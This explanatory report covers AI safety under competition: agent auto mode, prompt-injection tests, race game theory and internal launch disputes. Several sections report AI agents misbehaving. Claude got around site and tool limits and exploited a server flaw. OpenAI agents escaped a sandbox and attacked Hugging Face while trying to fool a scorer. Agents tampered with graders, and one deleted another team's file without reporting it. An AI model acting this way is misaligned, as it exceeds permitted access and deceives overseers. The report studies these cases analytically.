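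Anthropic offered auto mode as a preview in March 2026, and OpenAI released its version in April. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individuals and small teams, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

### Is the automatic check safer?

Developers argue that the trade-off between safety and convenience isn't fixed, because a good automatic check can be both safer and more convenient than asking a tired person for approval. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had faced. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed.

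Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

Another danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent that reads it. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, made 720 such attacks on Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review succeeded 5.83% of the time, though OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Auto mode explains little of Claude's result, because only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded even with no permission requests and no classifier.

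The argument is convincing for people who click through requests or have turned them off. It is weaker for people who read each one, and Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for them. When it made auto mode the default five months later, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Convenience also changes how much people delegate. In the experiment, testers let through 86.4% of dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11%, about an eighth as many. If people gave their agents eight times as much equally risky work, as many dangerous commands would get through as before. Nothing suggests an increase that large. Business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more finished pieces of code, although that is only a rough guide to how many actions their agents take. Still, Anthropic profits from longer jobs and promotes auto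 mode as a way to leave agents running for hours.

Safety advocates who demand more permission requests are asking for something that users dislike and that protects them poorly. They have a better case for fewer, more important questions. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a command, but 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. Asking users to approve the plan, and later any step that can't be undone, would interrupt them a few times in an afternoon instead of hundreds.

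### What agents did on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude during tests and the company's own internal use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States.

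Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than break-ins during cybersecurity tests that it had disclosed earlier in the year. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House, which then directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

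None of this shows how often customers' agents do such things, or that more permission requests would have prevented them. But it fits a problem that Trębacz and colleagues had described in April, which is that training an agent to finish the user's task creates pressure for it to treat restrictions as obstacles. For that reason, they gave the approval decision to a separate agent whose only job is to judge the action.

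Suspending web access was a real precaution that probably made Anthropic's tests less realistic, but it didn't take a feature away from any customer. Less than two weeks later, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. The two decisions are compatible if auto mode is safer than the requests it replaces. They also show that a company can restrict its own testing without giving up any advantage in competing for users.

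A more serious incident in July harmed another company. Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

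### Do the best-behaved agents sell?

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the software that scores their work. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

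These scores don't closely track sales. OpenAI's revenue stalled that autumn, while Google was gaining users with a model that cheated more. Anthropic is growing fast, and its models in the tracker include Opus 5, at 14.1%, as well as the two at 4.1%. There are too few companies, and their products differ too much in price and ability, to isolate the effect of good behaviour on sales. Customers also couldn't have used these scores to choose a safer product before December.

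Buyers have a reason to care about some kinds of cheating. A company that pays an agent to repair software gets nothing from a repair that passes the test without fixing the problem, so competition should help reduce that sort of cheating once customers can detect it. In another of Gray Swan's scenarios, though, a user asks for more space in a storage area shared by several teams. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The user got the space and might well have been satisfied, while the harm fell on the other team.

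The tracker also has no single safest agent. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, but they cheated more than OpenAI's. The estimates are uncertain enough that small differences near the top mean little. For Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, so it earns money from the industry it grades.

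### An appeal to keep reasoning readable

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. People or software can read it for signs that an agent is about to cheat or do something its user didn't authorise. In July 2025, about 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint appeal to preserve the ability to monitor models this way. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led the paper, and Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, two of the best-known scientists in the field, endorsed it.

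The researchers warned that readable reasoning was useful but fragile. Further training might make the text harder to read or less faithful to what the model is doing, and future models might not reason in words at all. They asked developers to measure how well monitors can use a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. They did not ask anyone to promise never to build a model with unreadable reasoning.

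Developers have done some of this. OpenAI published a set of tests for monitorability in December 2025. The same month, Anthropic added a note to its safety report on Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that, as before, it had not trained on the model's chain of thought. Such training can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good but doesn't reveal what it is doing. Trębacz and colleagues also count on chain-of-thought monitoring to address risks that automatic review can't, such as a model that deliberately hides its aims.

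The appeal probably deserves little credit for this. Anthropic described its policy as an existing practice, and researchers at the companies already wanted readable reasoning because it helps them find faults. Granting the request was also unlikely to lose the companies customers, because people who want an agent to finish a job have little reason to prefer one whose reasoning nobody can read. The pressure is more likely to come from competition to build more capable models. If models turn out to work much better or more cheaply without reasoning in words, a developer that keeps the reasoning readable will fall behind, and nobody who signed the appeal committed their company to accept that.

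## Why firms copy features they would rather not ship

A company's leaders may release a feature they dislike to avoid losing users to a rival that offers it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows which parts of this situation safety advocates could change.

### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms sell chatbots, and each must decide whether to ship a new companion feature. If both withhold it, each earns 50. A firm that ships it later loses h = 10 from harms such as lawsuits, bad press and customers who leave because they regret using it. If its rival withholds the feature, the firm that ships also takes business worth s = 20 from that rival. The table gives the firm's earnings first and the rival's second.

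| | Rival withholds | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| Firm withholds | 50 / 50 | 30 / 60 |
| Firm ships | 60 / 30 | 40 / 40 |

Shipping raises the firm's earnings from 50 to 60 if the rival withholds the feature, and from 30 to 40 if the rival ships it. Either way the firm gains s − h = 10, so shipping is a dominant strategy. The rival reasons the same way, so both ship and earn 40 each, when they would have earned 50 each if both had withheld. They earn less because neither wins business from the other and both pay for the harm. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma.

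Shipping is the dominant strategy whenever s, the business at stake, exceeds h, the cost of the harm. To change the outcome of a single round, advocates must lower s or raise h until h is larger. They can lower s by persuading customers not to switch over a missing feature, or raise h through bad publicity, the loss of valued staff or legal liability. In this example, they would have to more than double h or cut s by more than half. Convincing the two chief executives that the feature is bad would not change the outcome by itself, because both already prefer a world without it.

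h includes only costs that the firm itself pays, so it may stay at 10 even if the feature harms people who never sue, complain or cancel. A campaign's effect also depends on whose h it raises. If it raises h to 25 for only one firm, that firm withholds the feature and earns 30, while its rival ships it and earns 60.

Firms can also misjudge both numbers. Complaints about OpenAI's HH update showed that h was larger than the A/B test had indicated. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that s is close to zero for a chatbot even more flattering than today's.

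Firms can copy a feature without being trapped. If the companion feature brought new customers into the market, worth 15 to each firm when both ship, both would earn 55 and neither would regret shipping it. One way to distinguish the two cases is to ask whether the firms would welcome a rule that stopped all of them from shipping the feature. Trapped firms should welcome the rule, and firms that profit from the feature should oppose it. The test is imperfect, since a large company may also welcome a rule because it burdens smaller competitors.

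### When the firms meet again

Real firms make such choices repeatedly, so each can threaten to retaliate if the other ships. In the harshest version, both withhold the feature until one ships it, and then both ship in every later round. Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor, δ, which measures how much a firm values the next round's earnings compared with this round's. At δ = 0.9, a firm treats $100 in the next round as worth $90 now.

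A firm that keeps to the arrangement earns 50 every round. One that breaks it earns 60 once and 40 in every later round, which is worth the same as a steady 60(1 − δ) + 40δ. Restraint is at least as good when

50 ≥ 60 − 20δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5.

For other values of s and h, the threshold is 1 − h/s. Raising h lowers the threshold by reducing the gain from breaking the arrangement and increasing the loss from retaliation. So h can support restraint even when it is too small to stop a firm from shipping in a single round.

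δ depends on both how much a company discounts future profits and the chance that there will be a next round that matters. A company that discounts future profits by 12% a year has a quarterly discount factor of about 0.97, well above the 0.5 threshold. But if executives think there is an even chance each quarter that one firm will win the market for good, δ drops to about 0.49 and restraint fails. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, similarly argued that rapid progress in AI could turn a repeated game into something more like a single round.

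Secrecy also weakens the threat. If the rival takes k rounds to notice a broken promise, the cheat earns 60 for k rounds instead of one, and restraint requires δᵏ to be at least 0.5. Having more rivals can weaken the threat too. If a lone shipper can take 20 from each of the other firms, it gains 40 from two rivals and 80 from four, so the temptation grows while the punishment stays the same. The table shows the lowest discount factor that supports restraint.

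| Number of firms | Noticed after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

With five firms and a delay of four quarters, the company with a 12% annual discount rate is only just patient enough. Every firm has to meet the threshold, so the arrangement lasts only if the least patient one, perhaps a start-up running out of money, does. If a firm that shipped alone could win only 20 in total, however many rivals it had, adding firms would not change the threshold of 0.5.

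A companion feature or an agent that stops asking permission is hard to hide, because it wins customers only if they notice it. A promise to be less flattering is harder to enforce than a promise not to sell erotica, because a developer can easily hide how much weight it gives to users' approval in training.

Restraint isn't guaranteed even when it is possible, because both firms shipping in every round is also a stable outcome, however much the firms value future payoffs. A firm retaliates by releasing the feature that advocates object to, so if one firm breaks the arrangement, or the other wrongly thinks it has, users of both products suffer.

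### What helps rivals cooperate

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, treated safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by defecting. They named five factors that make cooperation more likely, and four correspond to entries in the payoff table. Firms are more likely to cooperate when they gain a lot from mutual restraint (the 50), lose little by holding back alone (the fall to 30), gain little by defecting alone (the rise to 60), and suffer badly if everyone defects (the 40).

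The remaining factor, trust between the firms, makes no difference in a single round of the two-firm game, because a firm certain that its rival will withhold the feature still earns more by shipping it. Trust matters if the game repeats, or if shipping is profitable only when the rival ships too. Advocates who bring executives together to build trust may therefore achieve a lot or nothing, depending on the payoffs.

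Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies, which gain from being early to market, do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and customers already make those companies pay for more of the harm they cause. In the game's terms, h is high for every drug company.

They assumed in their argument that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but admitted that this might be wrong. Later entrants can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. If copying a popular feature takes a month, the pioneer's advantage lasts only a month, and a cautious company loses less by waiting to see how the feature turns out. They also noted that the public sometimes benefits when firms fail to cooperate, as in a price war. An agreement to withhold a feature that is merely popular would leave customers worse off.

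### Does adding rivals make a race more dangerous?

In the two-firm game, a firm that ships the feature bears the consequences of the harm it causes. Formal models of AI races usually study a shared danger instead, in which one developer's carelessness can ruin everybody. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early and influential example, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. "Enmity", e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

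If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, then each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity mean less safety. More variation in skill means more safety, because a team gains less by cutting corners when skill mostly decides the race. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
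|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how skilled they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams also raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters enough. In that case, adding teams lowers the risk because a weak and reckless team is unlikely to win.

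Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that splitting an industry among more firms raises the danger. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and a larger share of the total goes to speed when there are more firms. Beyond a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has negative expected value for the firms themselves, yet they keep racing. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

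This would explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI, ask for regulation and still spend billions on building it. Such an executive has the preferences of a trapped firm in the two-firm game. The researchers say in the same article that a firm that convincingly commits to a slower, safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too. They also found that giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner but can make it safer when there are few firms, so limiting computing power can backfire.

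*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which each player decides how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning, but the probability of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone chooses. A player that is more careful than the most reckless one gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match. In every stable outcome in which players don't randomise, all players are equally reckless, however differently they value winning. How reckless they can be depends on the preferences of the player keenest to win.

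In this model, adding a second developer creates the danger, but adding more reduces it, at least if developers value winning much less than they fear catastrophe. When there are many developers, one that loosens safety slightly is less likely to change who wins. Polborn assumes that only the most reckless developer matters for safety, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms share a fixed pool of resources. Nobody has shown which assumption fits AI better, so the theory gives regulators little help in deciding whether two developers should merge.

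### Firms that can watch each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to what they learn. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change how fast they develop capability at any moment, which makes information useful for safety. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks as its rival's grows. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. When the more capable firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

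The result depends on how that risk compares with two thresholds. One unit of capability raises a firm's profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. The first threshold is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of keeping pace with safety. If the risk is below this, each prefers the race, and no threat can keep both at the safe pace. The second threshold is (1 − g)α, roughly the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races on. If the risk is above this, a firm does better by slowing down even against a rival that always races, so an all-out race cannot last. Between the thresholds, racing and pacing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

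With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller risk is enough to support pacing. Advocates who want developers to slow down therefore have a reason to fund safety research. They also have an opportunity when the risk lies between the two thresholds. Firms can then move from one stable outcome to the other without a new penalty if they are confident enough in each other to slow down together, since neither can get there alone.

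The firms in this model care about disaster only because it ends their profits, so a danger that would horrify the public can still be too small to stop them from shipping a feature.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms hide new models for a fixed period before releasing them. A firm that secretly races during that period builds a lead that its rival can never close. If the risk is in the middle range, firms can sustain pacing only if the hidden period is short enough, much as a delay in noticing raises the threshold in the two-firm game. They conclude that firms can gain by letting outsiders, such as embedded evaluators, report on their unreleased models. This reverses the lesson of *Racing to the Precipice* because firms can now use what they learn to retaliate. Telling developers how close their rivals are could still make things worse if there is no way to enforce a promise.

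*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which analyzes competition between countries, also argues that not every race is a prisoner's dilemma. If a government fears catastrophe enough, pausing is its best choice whatever its rival does. If it fears its rival's head start more, a race is the only stable outcome, even when both governments expect it to end in ruin. Changing leaders' beliefs about the danger can therefore change which game they are playing. In the two-firm game, that would mean persuading a chief executive that h is 25.

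### A race with numbers in it

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much competition speeds up AI developers. The model covers a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. They spend 5% on safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Safety knowledge accumulates each month and makes later stages less dangerous, so a slower takeoff is usually safer.

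Developers have two reasons to go faster than they would if they acted together. One is that the earliest to finish is more likely to win a commercial prize. At the model's settings, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. If all three developers speed up together, none improves its odds, just as two firms that both ship a feature win nothing from each other. The other reason is that a catastrophe caused by one developer destroys the value of all three, but each considers only its own loss and so counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds to the industry.

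Gan combines these into a "hurdle", the smallest reduction in danger for which a developer would accept one more month of delay. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability is an H of about 1.39. Developers acting together would accept a month's delay if it lowered H by 0.0025, which is their monthly discount rate. A racing developer needs a reduction of 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of that, 0.0025 is the discount rate, 0.005 comes from ignoring two-thirds of the hazard, and 0.075 comes from the prize.

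| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule sets the share that would be most profitable for the three developers together. At 0.06%, it almost shuts down capability research, and progress continues only because computing power doubles every six months in the model. Governments are unlikely to impose anything so strict. The version that allows a delay of at most a year is more realistic, but it leaves the probability of catastrophe at 47%.

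Requiring more safety research helps much less if developers keep racing. If every developer had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing developers would also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if they also followed a common rule. For a similar reason, Gan expects no slowing of the race from the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but no speed limit.

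A single developer's restraint also has a limited effect. If one of the three adopts the 0.06% share alone, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This 18-point reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. It would still be enormous if it were real, but the cautious developer would have to give up nearly all its chance of winning the prize, which drops from one in three to about 1% in Gan's formula.

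The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability, then adjusted how strongly the prize attracts them until they chose to do so. The model calculates how much a common rule would change the outcome of such a race, and therefore provides no evidence that a race would be this fast or this dangerous.

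The size of the benefit depends most on the starting probability. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The prize also accounts for less of the gap between racing and the common rule when the starting risk is lower. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in the 75% case and 69% in the 25% case. Removing it after developers already count all the hazard from their own research closes only 39% and 20%, respectively. The prize therefore causes most of the danger in some versions of the model but not in others.

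Another crucial assumption is that time makes AI safer. Gan sets the speed of safety learning so that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and half of that learning needs no dedicated computing power. Without safety learning, delay would only lengthen everyone's exposure to dangerous systems, and development would not slow under either racing or a common rule. The model also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does. Anyone who thinks safety research will achieve little until the most capable models exist has good reason to reject the 69-month result.

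Gan also finds that developers would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule if all of them published every capability finding immediately. No developer could then get ahead, and each one's research would move the whole industry forward. In practice, developers would publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign competitors could use whatever they published.

In this model, developers gain nothing from serving customers during the takeoff. The model describes the contest for capability and does not estimate how much flattery or how many careless agents competition produces. Its argument for common rules supports pacing research far more than limiting companion chatbots.

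### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also have the opposite effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies that use chatbots to answer customers. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the agencies and the provider can pay for extra safety training, which makes such accidents rarer.

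An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take business from its competitors. Competition therefore generally leads agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. This is also an arms race for the agencies, but it benefits customers. The model provider may invest too little, because its safety training benefits every agency and the fees it negotiates don't capture all of that benefit. Minimum safety standards raise investment in the model, although strict ones reduce profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

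Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and studies ordinary errors, which hurt the firm that makes them. In the two-firm game, such errors are like a feature with a high h and an s below zero, since an accident-prone product loses customers. The result fits botched software repairs better than flattery. Frontier developers are the providers in Tsoy's analysis, so the AI models they supply can get too little safety work even when competition among their business customers is healthy.

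### People playing the race

Most of this theory assumes that decision-makers calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. Pairs of participants chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development in each round. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Each Unsafe choice increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

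The researchers registered their main hypotheses before the experiment, and the results supported none of them. Participants with a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those with a maximum of 60%. People's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

Copying was the clearest of the other patterns in the 2,888 decisions, which were made by 338 participants in 172 pairs. If an opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high, other things being equal. Participants also tended to take more risk when they were behind and less when they were ahead, but this pattern was weaker, and its statistical significance depended on whether the analysis included each player's first choice. People who started with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later.

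These findings are exploratory, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them. The setbacks affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the task resembles the two-firm game more than a race towards a shared catastrophe. Unlike firms, people playing a short game have no lawyers, shareholders or safety staff to advise them.

If executives behave in the same way, raising h may achieve less than the theory predicts, since raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference. Companies that are losing users would be the hardest to persuade, whatever their leaders think of the feature. But participants were also more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had chosen it, so a developer that holds back first may have more influence on its rivals than a model of purely calculating players would predict.

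## What happens to safety objections inside companies

The game-theory models treat a company as a single player, but a launch decision usually involves several people with different goals, such as a product head responsible for growth and a safety team responsible for preventing harm. At OpenAI, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, frequently had to settle disputes between safety-minded researchers and a more "gung-ho" commercial team, according to Fortune (2024).

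### Who can stop a launch

People who object to a feature may have the right to advise, to set a test or to veto. The company is free to ignore advice. If a test is required, a model has to reach a certain result before it ships, but somebody still chooses the pass mark and can grant exceptions. A person with a veto can stop the launch even if everyone else wants it.

Most objectors can only advise. Testers thought OpenAI's HH update felt off, but the company launched it anyway. OpenAI's outside experts on mental health also only advise. When the company introduced them in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), it wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make".

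OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results for extreme dangers, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI set up in 2024, when the departure of prominent safety researchers had fuelled concern about the company's policies, as VentureBeat reported. OpenAI later said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. That power is close to a veto, but the committee relies on managers to brief it, so an objection that a manager dismisses may never reach it.

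Other people can influence whether a feature ships without having a formal say. Engineers can report that it doesn't work, and investors can question whether it is worth pursuing. A chief executive can also settle the argument by announcing the feature while staff are still debating it.

### Replika and the first ban on erotica

OpenAI's staff argued about artificial companions before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, the company let outside developers build products on its language model, including Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends. Replika's former head of AI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexual exchanges were common. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts.

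Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicide. It sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. In memos and on Slack, some employees argued that supplying Replika was too risky, and others replied that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for adult content.

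The objectors got what they wanted, but OpenAI gave up little by agreeing. It lost a customer when it had no mass-market chatbot of its own. The decision kept OpenAI out of the companion chatbot business, but Replika stayed in it.

By 2024, OpenAI itself was selling the product that users found attractive. During a livestreamed demonstration of ChatGPT's new voice, the chatbot became so flirtatious that the company cut the sound. Testers with early access told it "I'll miss you" when their work ended. This time OpenAI responded with research, the two projects with MIT that found that the heaviest users were doing worst.

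### The GPT-5 backlash and "Code Orange"

GPT-5's less validating manner was a win for OpenAI's safety staff. In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had given a presentation on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. Colleagues came up to him at lunch to say how much it mattered, and some described the experiences of relatives or friends.

Within days of GPT-5's release in August, OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again because users complained that the new model was cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". His message linked to a list of goals that included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

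That month, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore make ChatGPT friendlier again. Customers could choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations.

OpenAI still made some choices that favoured safety. It kept GPT-5 as its default, and an October update made the model better at recognising people in distress. A friendly tone may also do little damage if the model still disagrees when it should, since Cheng and colleagues found that endorsement, not warmth, affected people's judgment. But Altman's reasoning should worry safety staff. He used their progress as a reason to relax the limits, so their improvements made it easier to justify bringing back something riskier.

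### The adult mode

In August 2025, Altman told an interviewer that he was proud of OpenAI for resisting features that would "juice growth", such as a "sex bot avatar", but added that "sometimes we do get tempted". Two months later, he announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). The investor Mark Cuban predicted that parents would stop their children from using ChatGPT because OpenAI could not check ages well enough.

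Altman had not warned his employees. The announcement also came hours after OpenAI introduced its eight-member wellbeing council, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and every member opposed it. They argued that erotica could foster unhealthy dependence and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council it intended to go ahead.

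To keep minors out of ChatGPT's adult mode, OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with software instead of asking everyone for identification. At times the software misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that error rate about 12 million of them could have opened the adult mode. OpenAI could have set the software to classify more users as minors, but that would have shut out more of the adults the feature was meant for.

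OpenAI's engineers also had trouble with the erotica feature, because the company had trained its models to avoid sexual content and reversing that training reliably proved harder than expected. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, including incest, that were difficult to filter out. Employees warned that people might use the feature compulsively, want increasingly extreme content and neglect their real relationships. Some asked what the feature had to do with the company's mission.

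OpenAI moved the launch from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again without setting a new date, but said it was still coming. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. The company said it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

OpenAI kept the adult mode in its plans after hearing the council's unanimous objection, so the council's advice alone did not stop the feature. Technical trouble better explains the delays. But a company usually keeps working on a difficult feature if it expects a large reward, and two people told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for something with "relatively small upside". Altman, by contrast, had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue.

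The risk had also become easier to price. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The week it shelved the feature, it told investors that these lawsuits were among the top risks to its business. In terms of the two-firm game, OpenAI appeared to face a small s and a large h.

OpenAI was also abandoning other consumer experiments. Two days before the news about the adult mode, it announced the end of Sora, its video app, which used a lot of computing power relative to its revenue. A planned $1 billion investment from Disney collapsed as a result. Investors wanted OpenAI to combine ChatGPT with its coding tools and sell the result to businesses. OpenAI might therefore have dropped the adult mode even if nobody had raised a safety objection.

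Most likely, the objectors and the technical problems delayed the feature until the company dropped it because the business case was weak. The objectors' arguments probably also helped to make that case look weak, since investors' worry about reputation depended on the dangers that advisers and staff had described. Leaking the phrase "sexy suicide coach" to a newspaper may have had more effect than the council's unanimous opposition.

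In September 2026, OpenAI still had not set a launch date for ChatGPT's adult content option, and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Adults who want this material can get it from smaller companies that attract less scrutiny.

### Meta's chatbots and minors

At Meta, the chief executive appears to have overruled the safety staff. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal documents that New Mexico had filed in a lawsuit against the company. According to the documents, child-safety staff warned in early 2024 against companion chatbots capable of romantic role-play with minors. Employees also pushed for parental controls, and one wrote that managers had refused, saying the decision was Mark Zuckerberg's. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking and said the same documents showed Zuckerberg directing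 that sexually explicit chatbots not be available to younger users.

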